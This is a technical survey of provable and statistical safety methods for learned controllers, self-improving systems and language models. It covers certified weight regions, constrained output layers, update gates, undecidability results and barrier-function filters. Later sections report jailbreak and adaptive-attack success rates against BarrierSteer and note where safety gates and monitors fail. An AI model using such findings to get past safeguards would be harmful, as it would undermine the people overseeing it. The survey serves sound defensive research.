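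On a grid where three moves are safe and one leads into a hole, the safe moves need a total probability above 0.75 to guarantee that the most probable move is safe. Below the threshold, the most probable action can change from safe to unsafe even as the safe total rises. For example, with two safe actions and one unsafe action, probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 give a safe total of 0.60, and the most probable action is safe. Probabilities of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 give a safe total of 0.61, but the most probable action is unsafe.

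If interval bounds prove the condition for a whole box of weights, the theorem guarantees that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every critical state. The training algorithm, PPO, can then adapt the policy to a new task as usual, except that the weights are clipped to the box after each step.

The main test was Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The agent first learned one 4 by 4 map and then adapted to a second with holes in different places. The researchers compared their method with unconstrained training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The table gives results after adaptation, averaged over ten random seeds.

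| Method | Critical states with a safe choice, old map | Runs without a fall, old map | Reward, old map | Success, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After free training, the agent still chose a safe action in 88 per cent of critical states, but a single unsafe choice on its usual route is enough to end a run. In a second game, Poisoned Apple, agents trained by every method completed their runs on the old task safely, although those trained by the two uncertified methods chose an unsafe action in about 7 per cent of critical states. Their usual routes did not pass through those states, so test runs alone would not have revealed the problem.

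On an 8 by 8 map, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task, but its success rate on the new task fell to 0.88, while both other methods still scored 1.00. The table lists ten runs, but a rate of 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs.

Frozen Lake also makes adaptation easier because its network input, unlike Poisoned Apple's, includes a marker for the current map. If the marker is 0 on the old map, the weights attached to it have no effect there and can change freely.

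### What SafeAdapt assumes

The guarantee requires a finite number of states, so that the developer can check every critical one. This is easy on a 4 by 4 grid. For an aircraft, the developer would first have to divide the states into cells, as with a discrete shield.

The developer also needs a list of the actions that can lead to an unsafe state. Anisimov and colleagues point out that this takes less than a full model of the dynamics. The developer doesn't need to know how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state. But if the list omits an action that can lead into a hole, the guarantee doesn't cover that action.

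If every critical state must have a safe action, then from every state above the floor, some action must lead to another state above the floor. The whole region above the floor therefore has to be control invariant. It is in Frozen Lake, because the agent can stop next to a hole, but not in the aircraft example. At 110 m and a descent speed of 40 m/s, every action takes the aircraft below the 100 m floor within a second. At 150 m, a full pull-up keeps it above the floor for the next second, so one-step labeling would mark the pull-up as safe, although the aircraft can no longer avoid falling below 100 m. The developer would first have to compute the viability kernel and label as unsafe every action that leaves it. The paper suggests a related extension in which the labels would come from a shield.

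The guarantee applies only when the agent always takes its most probable action. During training, PPO samples actions according to their probabilities. A policy that gives its safe actions a total probability of 0.76 meets the 0.75 threshold but takes an unsafe action up to 24 per cent of the time when it samples.

Finally, the method protects only the old task. While the agent learns the new map, it can fall into any of the new holes, and the box may not contain a policy that solves the new task. The method therefore suits a system that will return to its old task, such as a warehouse robot that learns a second building but still works in the first.

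### Networks that satisfy a constraint for any weights

A developer can also build the constraint into the network so that no weight setting can violate it. Some ordinary components already do this, such as the sigmoid function, which always outputs a number between 0 and 1. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees* (Min and Azizan, 2024) describes HardNet, which handles linear constraints that change with the input.

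For a single constraint a(x)·y ≤ b(x), HardNet adds a final layer that turns the network's raw output f(x) into

y = f(x) − a(x) max(0, a(x)·f(x) − b(x)) / ‖a(x)‖².

If the raw output meets the constraint, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves it to the nearest permitted point. For example, suppose the first output must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, a raw output of (3, 5) violates this constraint, so the layer changes it to (4, 4).

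With several constraints, a(x) becomes a matrix A(x) with one row for each constraint, and the layer computes

y = f − A⁺ max(0, Af − b),

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If the rows of A are linearly independent, AA⁺ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by A then gives Ay = Af − max(0, Af − b), which is never greater than b in any row. The raw output f can be anything, so the result holds for all weights.

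Min and Azizan prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough network with this final layer can approximate, as closely as desired, any function that meets the constraints. Gradients also pass through the layer during training, so the network learns to work with the corrections.

HardNet was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles. The constraint was the barrier condition for each obstacle, calculated from the known dynamics.

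| Controller | Cost | Largest accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 421.92 | 157.62 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480.10 | 6.92 |
| HardNet | 518.85 | 0 |

HardNet had no violations, at a cost about 8 per cent higher than that of the penalty.

HardNet's proof requires independent rows, which rules out many control problems because the rows cannot be independent when there are more constraints than outputs. The proof does not cover even the simple case of the aircraft, which has one output, its upward acceleration, and two constraints, a minimum set by the barrier condition and a maximum set by the engine and wings.

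*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. When the raw output violates a constraint, the final layer, CAffNet-Lite, calculates a list of candidate outputs. Some lie on the boundary of a single constraint, and others lie where the boundaries of *n* constraints meet, where *n* is the number of outputs. The layer discards candidates that violate any constraint and chooses the remaining one closest to the raw output. If the actuators' limits bound the permitted set, the set has a corner, and every corner is on the list, so at least one candidate always remains. The list can get long, with 66 candidates for 11 constraints and two outputs.

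In a simulated task with three obstacles and limits on position and speed, CAffNet-Lite violated no constraints. HardNet, whose proof requires conditions that this task did not meet, violated constraints in 2.97 per cent of cases, about as often as a plain network.

Zhao and colleagues also train the constant α in the barrier condition as a second network, so its value can vary from state to state. α multiplies h, so it has no effect at the edge of the safe set, where h is zero. But their theorem assumes that some action always meets the condition, and some settings of the second network don't ensure this. Suppose the network gives α = −0.5 for the aircraft at 220 m and 40 m/s, where h = 40. The condition u ≥ 10 − 10αh/v then requires 15 m/s², but the aircraft can produce at most 10. For the aircraft, a developer can prevent this with an output function that keeps α at zero or above.

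### Policies that choose among proved controllers

A learned policy can also choose from a list of controllers instead of setting the action directly. If every controller keeps the system in the same safe set, any sequence of choices does too, and the policy's weights affect only performance. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated quadcopter that has to reach a point and hover there.

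The trained policy, two versions of it that sometimes chose at random, and a policy that always chose at random each completed 40 runs without breaking a limit. The trained policy earned an average reward of −1,873 and switched controllers about 27 times per run, while the fully random policy earned −2,353 and switched about 987 times. At 95 per cent confidence, 40 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7 per cent.

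The proof has a gap, because it shows that each controller has a safe set, but the formula for the set depends on the controller, and the proof does not identify a single set that every controller keeps the state inside. Two rules that are each safe alone can be unsafe when a policy alternates between them. Suppose that rule A sends the state (x, y) to (0, 2x) and rule B sends it to (2y, 0). Either rule, applied twice, brings every state to (0, 0). But if a policy alternates between them, starting with A, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and keeps growing without limit.

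The random quadcopter policy switched controllers at almost every one of its 1,000 time steps and stayed within its limits, so these controllers may well be compatible. To prove that they are, Tsai and colleagues would have to find one set that every controller on the list keeps forward invariant. They could also prove that switching is safe as long as each controller runs long enough before the next switch.

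### When a bound on outputs keeps the system safe

A network can satisfy a constraint on its output at every step while the system breaks its floor. If the constraint only limits the aircraft's upward acceleration to between 0 and 10 m/s², the network can keep commanding 0 while the aircraft descends to the ground. The barrier condition is the right kind of constraint because it links the action to how the state changes. But it has to use the true dynamics, so HardNet and CAffNet-Lite depend on the same model and safe set as a separate safety filter.

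In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) try to avoid needing a full model. They add a buffer next to the unsafe region and make the network's output an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant) inside the buffer. If the dynamics are also affine there, the speed towards the unsafe region is greatest at one of the buffer's corners, so checking the corners is enough. For other dynamics, the method adds a margin based on a numerical estimate of how far they are from affine. An estimate from samples can be too low, as can any error bound based only on data.

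The design makes the policy easy to check, but it does not make every weight setting safe. Training still has to find a policy that pushes the state away from the unsafe region, and Bouvier and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on training converging.

*Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) builds invariance into a learned model of the dynamics instead of a policy. The network assigns an energy to each state and is structured so that only outside inputs can increase that energy. A region of low energy is forward invariant if, everywhere on its edge, the system loses energy at least as fast as the permitted inputs can add it.

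For example, in a model with one state component, ż = −z + u, the energy z²/2 changes at the rate −z² + zu. At z = ±2, the −z² term removes energy at a rate of 4, and the input adds energy at a rate of at most 2|u|. The region from −2 to 2 is therefore forward invariant for all inputs with |u| ≤ 2.

The proof applies only to the learned model. If the real system follows ż = −z + u + 0.5, an input of 2 at z = 2 moves the state out of the region at a speed of 0.5. If the developer knows that the model's error never exceeds 0.5, limiting the inputs to 1.5 makes the region invariant for the real system too. Betteti and colleagues extend their certificates this way, provided the developer has an explicit bound on the model's error.

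## Errors that add up over many updates, and what cannot be decided

When no certified weight region leaves enough room to learn, a developer can test each new version of the system and accept or reject it. Any such test sometimes makes mistakes, and over many updates they add up. If a test has a 1 per cent chance of passing an unsafe version, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe version gets through in 100 updates is

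1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

This assumes that every proposed version is unsafe. If only one in ten is unsafe, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent per update and about 10 per cent over 100 updates. The cumulative risk reaches 63 per cent again after 1,000 updates.

### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues published a general design for a statistical gate, the Seldonian algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the design to language models. The algorithm works in four steps:

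1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose candidate weights.
3. On the other part, it computes an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the system may fail in at most 1 per cent of cases, δ is 0.05, and the developer has held out 1,000 cases. An exact binomial test accepts the candidate if it fails in at most four of them. A candidate with a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

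The probability describes the algorithm, not the weights it returns. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that a given set of weights is either safe or not, so its probability of being safe is 0 or 1. δ limits how often the whole procedure would return unsafe weights if the developer repeated it with new data. This limit applies to each run separately, so over 100 runs the chance of getting unsafe weights at least once can be higher than δ.

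### Spreading a fixed error budget over all updates

To limit the total risk, the developer can make the test stricter each time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, allow the k-th test an error of

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the error levels add up to at most δ, however many tests are run. The chance of ever accepting a bad update is at most this sum, so it is at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it, and the developer must fix each test's error level before seeing that test's data. Tests of rejected candidates also count toward δ.

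An error that shrinks more slowly may not be enough. If the error allowed at update k is 1 per cent divided by k, the total is about 5 per cent after 100 updates and 14 per cent after a million, and it grows without limit. A developer who knows there will be only 100 updates can allow each test a hundredth of the total allowed error.

Stricter tests need more data. The table shows how many cases a developer needs to confirm a floor of 0.99 with a total error budget of 5 per cent, assuming the candidate passes every case.

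| Test number | Permitted error | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 368 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 766 |
| 100 | 1 in 202,000 | 1,216 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 trillion | 3,048 |

The number of cases a test needs grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. But every test needs fresh cases, so the first 100 tests use about 103,000 in total, compared with 29,900 if the permitted error stays at 5 per cent for each test.

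Good candidates also become less likely to pass. A candidate that succeeds in 99.5 per cent of cases is above the floor, but its chance of completing the first test without a failure is 16 per cent, falling to 0.2 per cent for the hundredth test. To accept such candidates reliably, the developer has to allow some failures and use many more cases.

Wu and colleagues use their error budget to prevent updates that bring no improvement, but the same accounting applies to updates that break a floor. In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted every change that passed a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5 per cent of runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, no run did, but testing took about nine times as many evaluations. Allowing a fixed error of 5 per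 cent per test also let through no unhelpful changes and took slightly fewer evaluations than the budget, so this task did not need the budget's guarantee.

In a synthetic test limited to 512 samples, a real but modest improvement had a 29 per cent chance of passing at an error level of 5 per cent. At the error level allowed for the tenth test, that chance fell to 5 per cent, and no test with 512 samples could have raised it above 15 per cent. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, likewise find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far a system can improve under such a rule.

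### Reusing a test set

Developers are tempted to reuse old test cases because new ones are expensive. Suppose a system fails 9 of 299 test cases, and the developer corrects only those nine answers. The new version passes all 299, which would normally confirm a floor of 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. But its true success rate may still be about 97 per cent, because the developer fixed only the cases in the test.

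In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) limit this problem by telling the developer only whether each version passed. The next version can then depend on the test data only through the earlier yes-or-no results. Over T updates, the developer might submit any of 2ᵀ − 1 versions, counting every possible history of results. Dividing the permitted error by this number keeps the total error within the permitted limit, whichever of these versions the developer submits.

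For 100 updates and a total error of 5 per cent, this correction requires 7,195 cases without a failure instead of 299. That is far fewer than the 103,000 fresh cases above, but the developer must set the number of updates in advance and must never learn which cases failed. The correction is stricter than necessary when successive versions are similar. Feng and colleagues make it less strict by passing the error allowance of an approved version on to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, substantially more good updates passed, and the error was still controlled.

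Updates can also lower safety even when every test result is correct. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines policies for approving updates to medical software. Such policies sometimes accept a new version that is at most slightly worse than the current one. If each update may lose 0.2 percentage points, 50 correct approvals can reduce a success rate from 99.5 to 89.5 per cent, a gradual decline called bio-creep. A gate that compares every version with the fixed floor keeps bio-creep from taking the success rate below that floor.

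### A limit on classifier gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk finite and still accept improvements forever. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th update if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens requires

Σδₙ < ∞ and Σtₙ = ∞.

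A gate with a constant error rate keeps accepting safe updates, but its total risk grows without limit as updates continue. Rejecting every update would keep the risk finite and stop the system from improving.

The main theorem covers gates that classify updates by a set of measured features. It assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that wherever safe updates can appear in the feature space, unsafe ones can too. Let P⁻ be the distribution of unsafe updates, A the set of features that the gate accepts, and r(x) how many times more likely the features x are for a safe update than for an unsafe one. Then tₙ is the integral of r over A with respect to P⁻. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives

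tₙ ≤ (∫rᵃ dP⁻)^(1/a) · δₙ^(1 − 1/a) = C·δₙ^β,

where a is greater than 1 and β = 1 − 1/a. The constant C is finite if r is not too large too often.

Suppose δₙ is at most c/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, so the total risk is finite. Then tₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). If C is finite for a large enough a, the developer can choose a so that pβ is also greater than 1, which makes the sum of all the tₙ finite. For example, with p = 2 and a = 3, tₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3). The gate accepts only a finite number of safe updates on average, even if the system proposes them forever.

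Scrivens also calculates the best possible result over a fixed number of updates. Suppose the feature values of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With a million updates and a total risk of 1, each δₙ is one in a million, and the best classifier accepts a safe update with probability 0.000087. It would therefore accept about 87 updates even if all million were safe. Scrivens gives a figure of about 500,000 for a proof-based gate.

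### What the limit depends on

The theorem does not cover every way of shrinking the error. If δₙ is 1/(n ln²n), the total risk is finite, but the bound no longer forces the number of acceptances to be finite. Scrivens concedes that the best classifier can then meet both conditions in principle. The limit of 87 still applies because it holds however the developer divides the risk among the million updates.

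That limit depends heavily on how well the features separate safe updates from unsafe ones. By the same formula, a separation of two standard deviations raises it from 87 to about 2,900, and a separation of five raises it to about 597,000, more than the proof-based gate's figure.

A developer can increase the separation between safe and unsafe candidates by testing each candidate on more cases. If one case separates them by 0.1 standard deviations, 100 independent cases separate them by 1 standard deviation, and 2,500 cases by 5. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for statistical gates, but their proof assumes a fixed bound on how strong the evidence from each test can be. A developer can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence for later tests. Testing a million updates on 2,500 cases each would take 2.5 billion cases, and candidates very close to the floor would still be hard to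 classify.

The proof-based gate starts from weights θ₀ that already meet the floor with a margin m. Suppose the safety measure changes by at most L for each unit of distance in weight space. The gate accepts new weights θ exactly when

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The weights in this ball are certified safe, so the gate never accepts an unsafe update. This does not contradict the theorem, because its overlap assumption fails inside the ball. A classifier that measured the distance from θ₀ could draw the same boundary, but the proof guarantees that the region contains no unsafe weights, which training a classifier on examples cannot do.

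The figure of 500,000 comes from assuming that the gate accepts half of the updates, which is possible only if they are small enough. It is the number of accepted updates, whether or not they improve the system. All of them could lie inside one small ball, where little further improvement may be possible. To move outside that ball, the developer has to verify a new centre and construct a new ball around it.

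### The companion experiments

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested both kinds of gate on a simulated robot that had to avoid three obstacles. The robot's controller had 240 weights. None of the 18 classifier gates met the two conditions. One neural network classified its training examples perfectly, but its false-acceptance rates still added up to more than 50.

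These failures are weaker support for the theorem than they seem. Most of the classifiers used a fixed threshold, so their error rates did not shrink and their total risk had to grow without limit. They also classified each update from its weights, without running the new controller. When Scrivens gave two other gates full access to the safety check, neither accepted an unsafe update in 200 steps, though each check took much longer.

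The ball gate accepted all 500 updates in its test, and none was unsafe. Each decision took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full safety check. But the updates were about 30 times smaller than those in the classifier tests, and at the larger size the gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million.

Scrivens calculated provable values of L for controllers with up to 17,408 weights. The resulting balls contained no unsafe weights in any test, but their radius fell from 0.009 for 84 weights to 0.00003 for 17,408. Other experiments estimated L from random changes to the weights and multiplied it by a safety factor. In one, a simulated arm had to avoid obstacles while the gate moved from ball to ball. The gate accepted six unsafe updates in one of five runs and none in the other four, which could not have happened if the margin and L had both been correct.

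The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned by training about 1.26 million added weights. Of 200 updates, 158 stayed inside the current ball and needed no further check. The other 42 all passed a safety check with ten adversarial prompts. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed, and the model failed the check at the end of training.

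In the repeat, a similar share of updates, about 76 per cent, fell inside the ball, which Scrivens takes as evidence that the method works with any safety check. But the similarity also shows that the ball hardly responded to problems that the longer check found. The values of L were estimates here too. A model either refuses a prompt or does not, and an arbitrarily small change in the weights can change which it does. A limit on the network's numerical outputs does not by itself limit how many prompts it refuses.

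### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, meaning one that depends on the outputs it produces for its inputs and not on how its code is written. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever issues a forbidden command. If a developer had such a procedure, they could take any program M and input w and write a new program that simulates M on w, then issues a forbidden command if the simulation stops. The new program would issue that command exactly when M stops on w, so the procedure could decide whether any given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

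The theorem rules out a procedure that correctly answers yes or no for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. It also allows a gate that accepts only programs it can prove safe. Such a gate never accepts an unsafe program, but it will reject some safe ones.

A neural network with a fixed number of layers is an easier case because it always finishes after a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a developer can in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. This is rarely practical, since checking every 100-bit input at a billion checks a second would take about 40 trillion years. Interval bounds can sometimes prove the same result without checking each input.

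Limiting the number of steps also makes the question decidable for a system with finitely many states and actions, because the developer can follow every possible run to its end. Without a limit, a language model in an agent program can keep calling itself, and it may be impossible to tell in advance whether it will stop.

### Building systems that can be verified

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts and operations that developers have already proved safe, instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards. They also want every system to stop after a limited time, which a step counter can enforce. Their alternative, a penalty that rises with running time, favors stopping but does not guarantee it.

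For systems that always stop, Melo and colleagues propose a safety filter that checks each output with a judge function. The guarantee then depends on the judge function being correct, and they regard writing a correct one as the main practical difficulty.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always stop. For example, a program could take a number n, simulate another program M for n steps, and issue a forbidden command if M has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it is safe for every n only if M never stops, which no algorithm can decide for every M. To make safety decidable, the developer also needs a limit on the size of the inputs, which Melo and colleagues assume in their neural-network example.

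In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that limiting a system to finite hardware does not solve the general problem. An algorithm can check any one finite system, though this may take impractically long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. A developer therefore cannot have one complete method for checking a property across all possible finite configurations.

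Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. If the rewriting rule can turn some safe programs into unsafe ones, then, under certain technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. A network whose weights stay in a certified box can change its behaviour at every update and still keep its floor, so guaranteeing the floor doesn't require deciding what an arbitrary rewrite would do. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem may not apply when a developer restricts the permitted changes, though this also reduces the system's ability to improve.

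He also proves that any gate that checks a finite set of cases can pass an unsafe system forever. His example is a system that behaves correctly only on the cases the gate checks. This requires the system's design to depend on those cases, which a developer can prevent by drawing them at random after finalizing the system. With enough cases, a system below the floor then has only a small chance of passing.

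## Language models and software agents

To enforce a floor, a developer needs the system's state, a rule for how the state changes, and a measure of safety. A language model supplies the first two in an unusually simple form. It writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a selection program picks one and adds it to the text. If the state x is the text so far and t is the chosen token, the running dynamics are

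xₖ₊₁ = xₖ ⊕ tₖ,

where ⊕ means adding the token at the end. This rule is exact, so a filter for text doesn't need the error margins that a filter for an aircraft needs.

A numeric safety floor is hard to guarantee for a language model because no instrument measures the harm in a text the way an altimeter measures altitude. Developers instead train a second model, called a classifier, to estimate the harm. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to browse websites, run programs or make payments. A floor is also hard to guarantee for an agent because its state includes the accounts, files and people that its actions affect, and nobody has a complete rule for how those respond.

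| | Aircraft | Text generation | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Altitude and descent speed | The text so far | The text, plus accounts, files and people |
| Dynamics | Known, with a bounded error | Exact | Mostly unknown |
| Measure | Altitude in metres | A classifier's score | Exact for money spent, a rough estimate for most harms |

### Filtering one token at a time

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, put a safety filter between the language model and the program that picks the next token. A classifier gives each text x a score h(x), which is zero or more if the text is acceptable. The filter permits a token only if

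h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γh(x),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. After k tokens the score is at least γᵏ times the starting score, so a text that starts at or above zero never falls below it. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no smaller change to the probabilities, by a standard measure of difference, would satisfy the condition with certainty.

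The goal in their test was a positive tone, which is easier to score than harmlessness. The classifier estimates how likely a text is to be positive, neutral or negative, and h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. A text with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has h = 0.5. With γ = 0.4, the filter rejects any token that would bring h below 0.2.

The language model was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It added up to 30 tokens to each of 50 five-token openings from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers chose openings that scored as positive but whose continuations by the unfiltered model did not. Another language model then graded the results.

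| Filter | Positive tone | Naturalness | Tokens rejected per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | About 10,500 | 0.548 |

With γ = 0, the filter only stops the score from going below zero. Values up to 0.8 produced text with about the same tone, so the gradual slowdown that makes barrier functions useful for machines added little here. With γ = 1, the filter doesn't let the score fall at all. Under this rule, one text's score kept rising as the text went from ordinary agreement to the nonsensical "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa".

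The classifier learned from complete texts, so it can misjudge half a sentence. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a token-by-token filter may block before the second half arrives. Their other version, which checks three tokens at a time, produced no text that the classifier rated as non-positive, even with only two candidate continuations at each step. A method that picked the better of two candidates had a non-positive rate of 30 per cent.

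The filter also needs at least one permitted token at every step, and the paper doesn't prove that one always exists. A developer can solve this by letting the filter end the text when no token is permitted. Ending the text leaves the state unchanged, so an acceptable score stays acceptable, although the reader may get an incomplete answer.

### Steering hidden states

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply barrier functions inside the language model. For every token, the network computes long lists of numbers, one list per layer, and each list is a *hidden state*. Their method, BarrierSteer, works in three steps:

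1. It runs the language model on answers labelled safe or unsafe and records the hidden state for every token at layer 20.
2. It trains small networks, the barriers, to give values of zero or more for safe hidden states. For unsafe ones, at least one barrier should be negative.
3. While the model writes, it checks each new hidden state and corrects any that the barriers reject.

If z is the hidden state and b the barrier, the correction uses the direction u that solves

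minimise ‖u − (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇b(zₜ)·u ≥ −αb(zₜ),

and replaces zₜ with zₜ₋₁ + u. Suppose b was 0.5 at the previous token and is −0.5 now, with α = 0.01. The condition requires b to rise by at least 0.005 from its previous value, so if b is roughly linear, the corrected state has a value of about 0.505. The correction is much weaker if the text is already outside the safe region. When b is −1 and the state would otherwise stay still, the shortfall shrinks by only 1 per cent per token, and 37 per cent of it remains after 100 tokens.

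To enforce several barriers at once, BarrierSteer merges them into

B = −(1/κ) ln(Σ e^(−κbₖ)).

B is never larger than the smallest barrier value, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every barrier is at least zero. With 14 barriers and κ = 100, B is at most 0.026 below that value. The researchers trained 14 barriers on different categories of harm and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model. Without steering, the model gave harmful answers to 22.8 per cent of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

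The main test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. The barriers were trained on 320 harmful behaviours and nine kinds of attack. The test used 80 new behaviours with the same nine kinds of attack, plus an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to get past the defence. The table gives results without and with steering, at α = 0.01.

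| Language model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all attacks of the kinds it was trained on. On Gemma, the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time, and results varied widely between training runs. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success to 2.7 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless requests and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.7 to 37.8. Tran and colleagues say BarrierSteer preserved the models' usefulness, which is accurate for three of the four models, but Qwen2's score on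 school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 even at α = 0.01.

The theorem by Tran and colleagues shows that each correction satisfies the barrier condition under a local approximation, in which the hidden state moves smoothly and the correction sets its direction. Real hidden states jump from token to token, and the next one depends on a word the selection program has not yet picked. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the token filter, which checks the actual score of each new text. Tran and colleagues also say that their guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended meaning of safety and is not a strict worst-case guarantee about the text.

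A more theoretical approach treats the network's layers as points in time. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) add one token to the front of the prompt and let a controller steer it as the computation passes through the layers. The steered token can't directly change the toxicity score of the prompt's last token, which determines the next word. It can only change how fast that score changes, so the researchers use a second-order barrier function, which includes this rate of change. They conclude that suitable steering can keep the score below a chosen threshold.

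The result assumes a smooth classifier, a safe starting point and no limit on steering strength. The paper includes no controller design or experiments. The proof also has a gap. It shows that, for any one set of token states, the steering works for almost every choice of network weights. The theorem needs the same weights to work for all the token states in the region at once, which does not follow. For example, a − y is non-zero for almost every a when y is fixed, but no single a keeps it non-zero for every y.

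### Judging consequences

Ending a text early is usually safe, but an agent that stops steering a moving car will probably crash it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Pandya, Bland and colleagues describe a guardrail for agents. They define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the wording of the agent's output.

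The guardrail, ReGuard, estimates the same value that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes, which is the smallest future margin above the floor under the best available actions. A grid of all possible text descriptions would be impossibly large, so a small language model is trained to estimate the value by reinforcement learning in a simulator. ReGuard allows the agent's proposed action if its estimated value is positive and otherwise substitutes its own recovery action.

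One test shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. A shopping agent had to bring a cart under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. The cart held seven, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An unguarded Llama model removed the $68.50 item, then the ones at $23.95 and $14.47. The two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together, so the model could no longer succeed and the cart was outside the viability kernel, with two removals still to go before checkout. The model checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard brought the same cart down to $40.94.

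ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the unguarded model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also kept seven within budget with no special training. These differences are weak evidence because the test used only eight carts.

The driving test was larger. The car moved at a constant speed, and each method steered it left, right or straight ahead. One controller had access to the true state of the car and the obstacles, while the other methods received only a written description.

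| Method in control of the car | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
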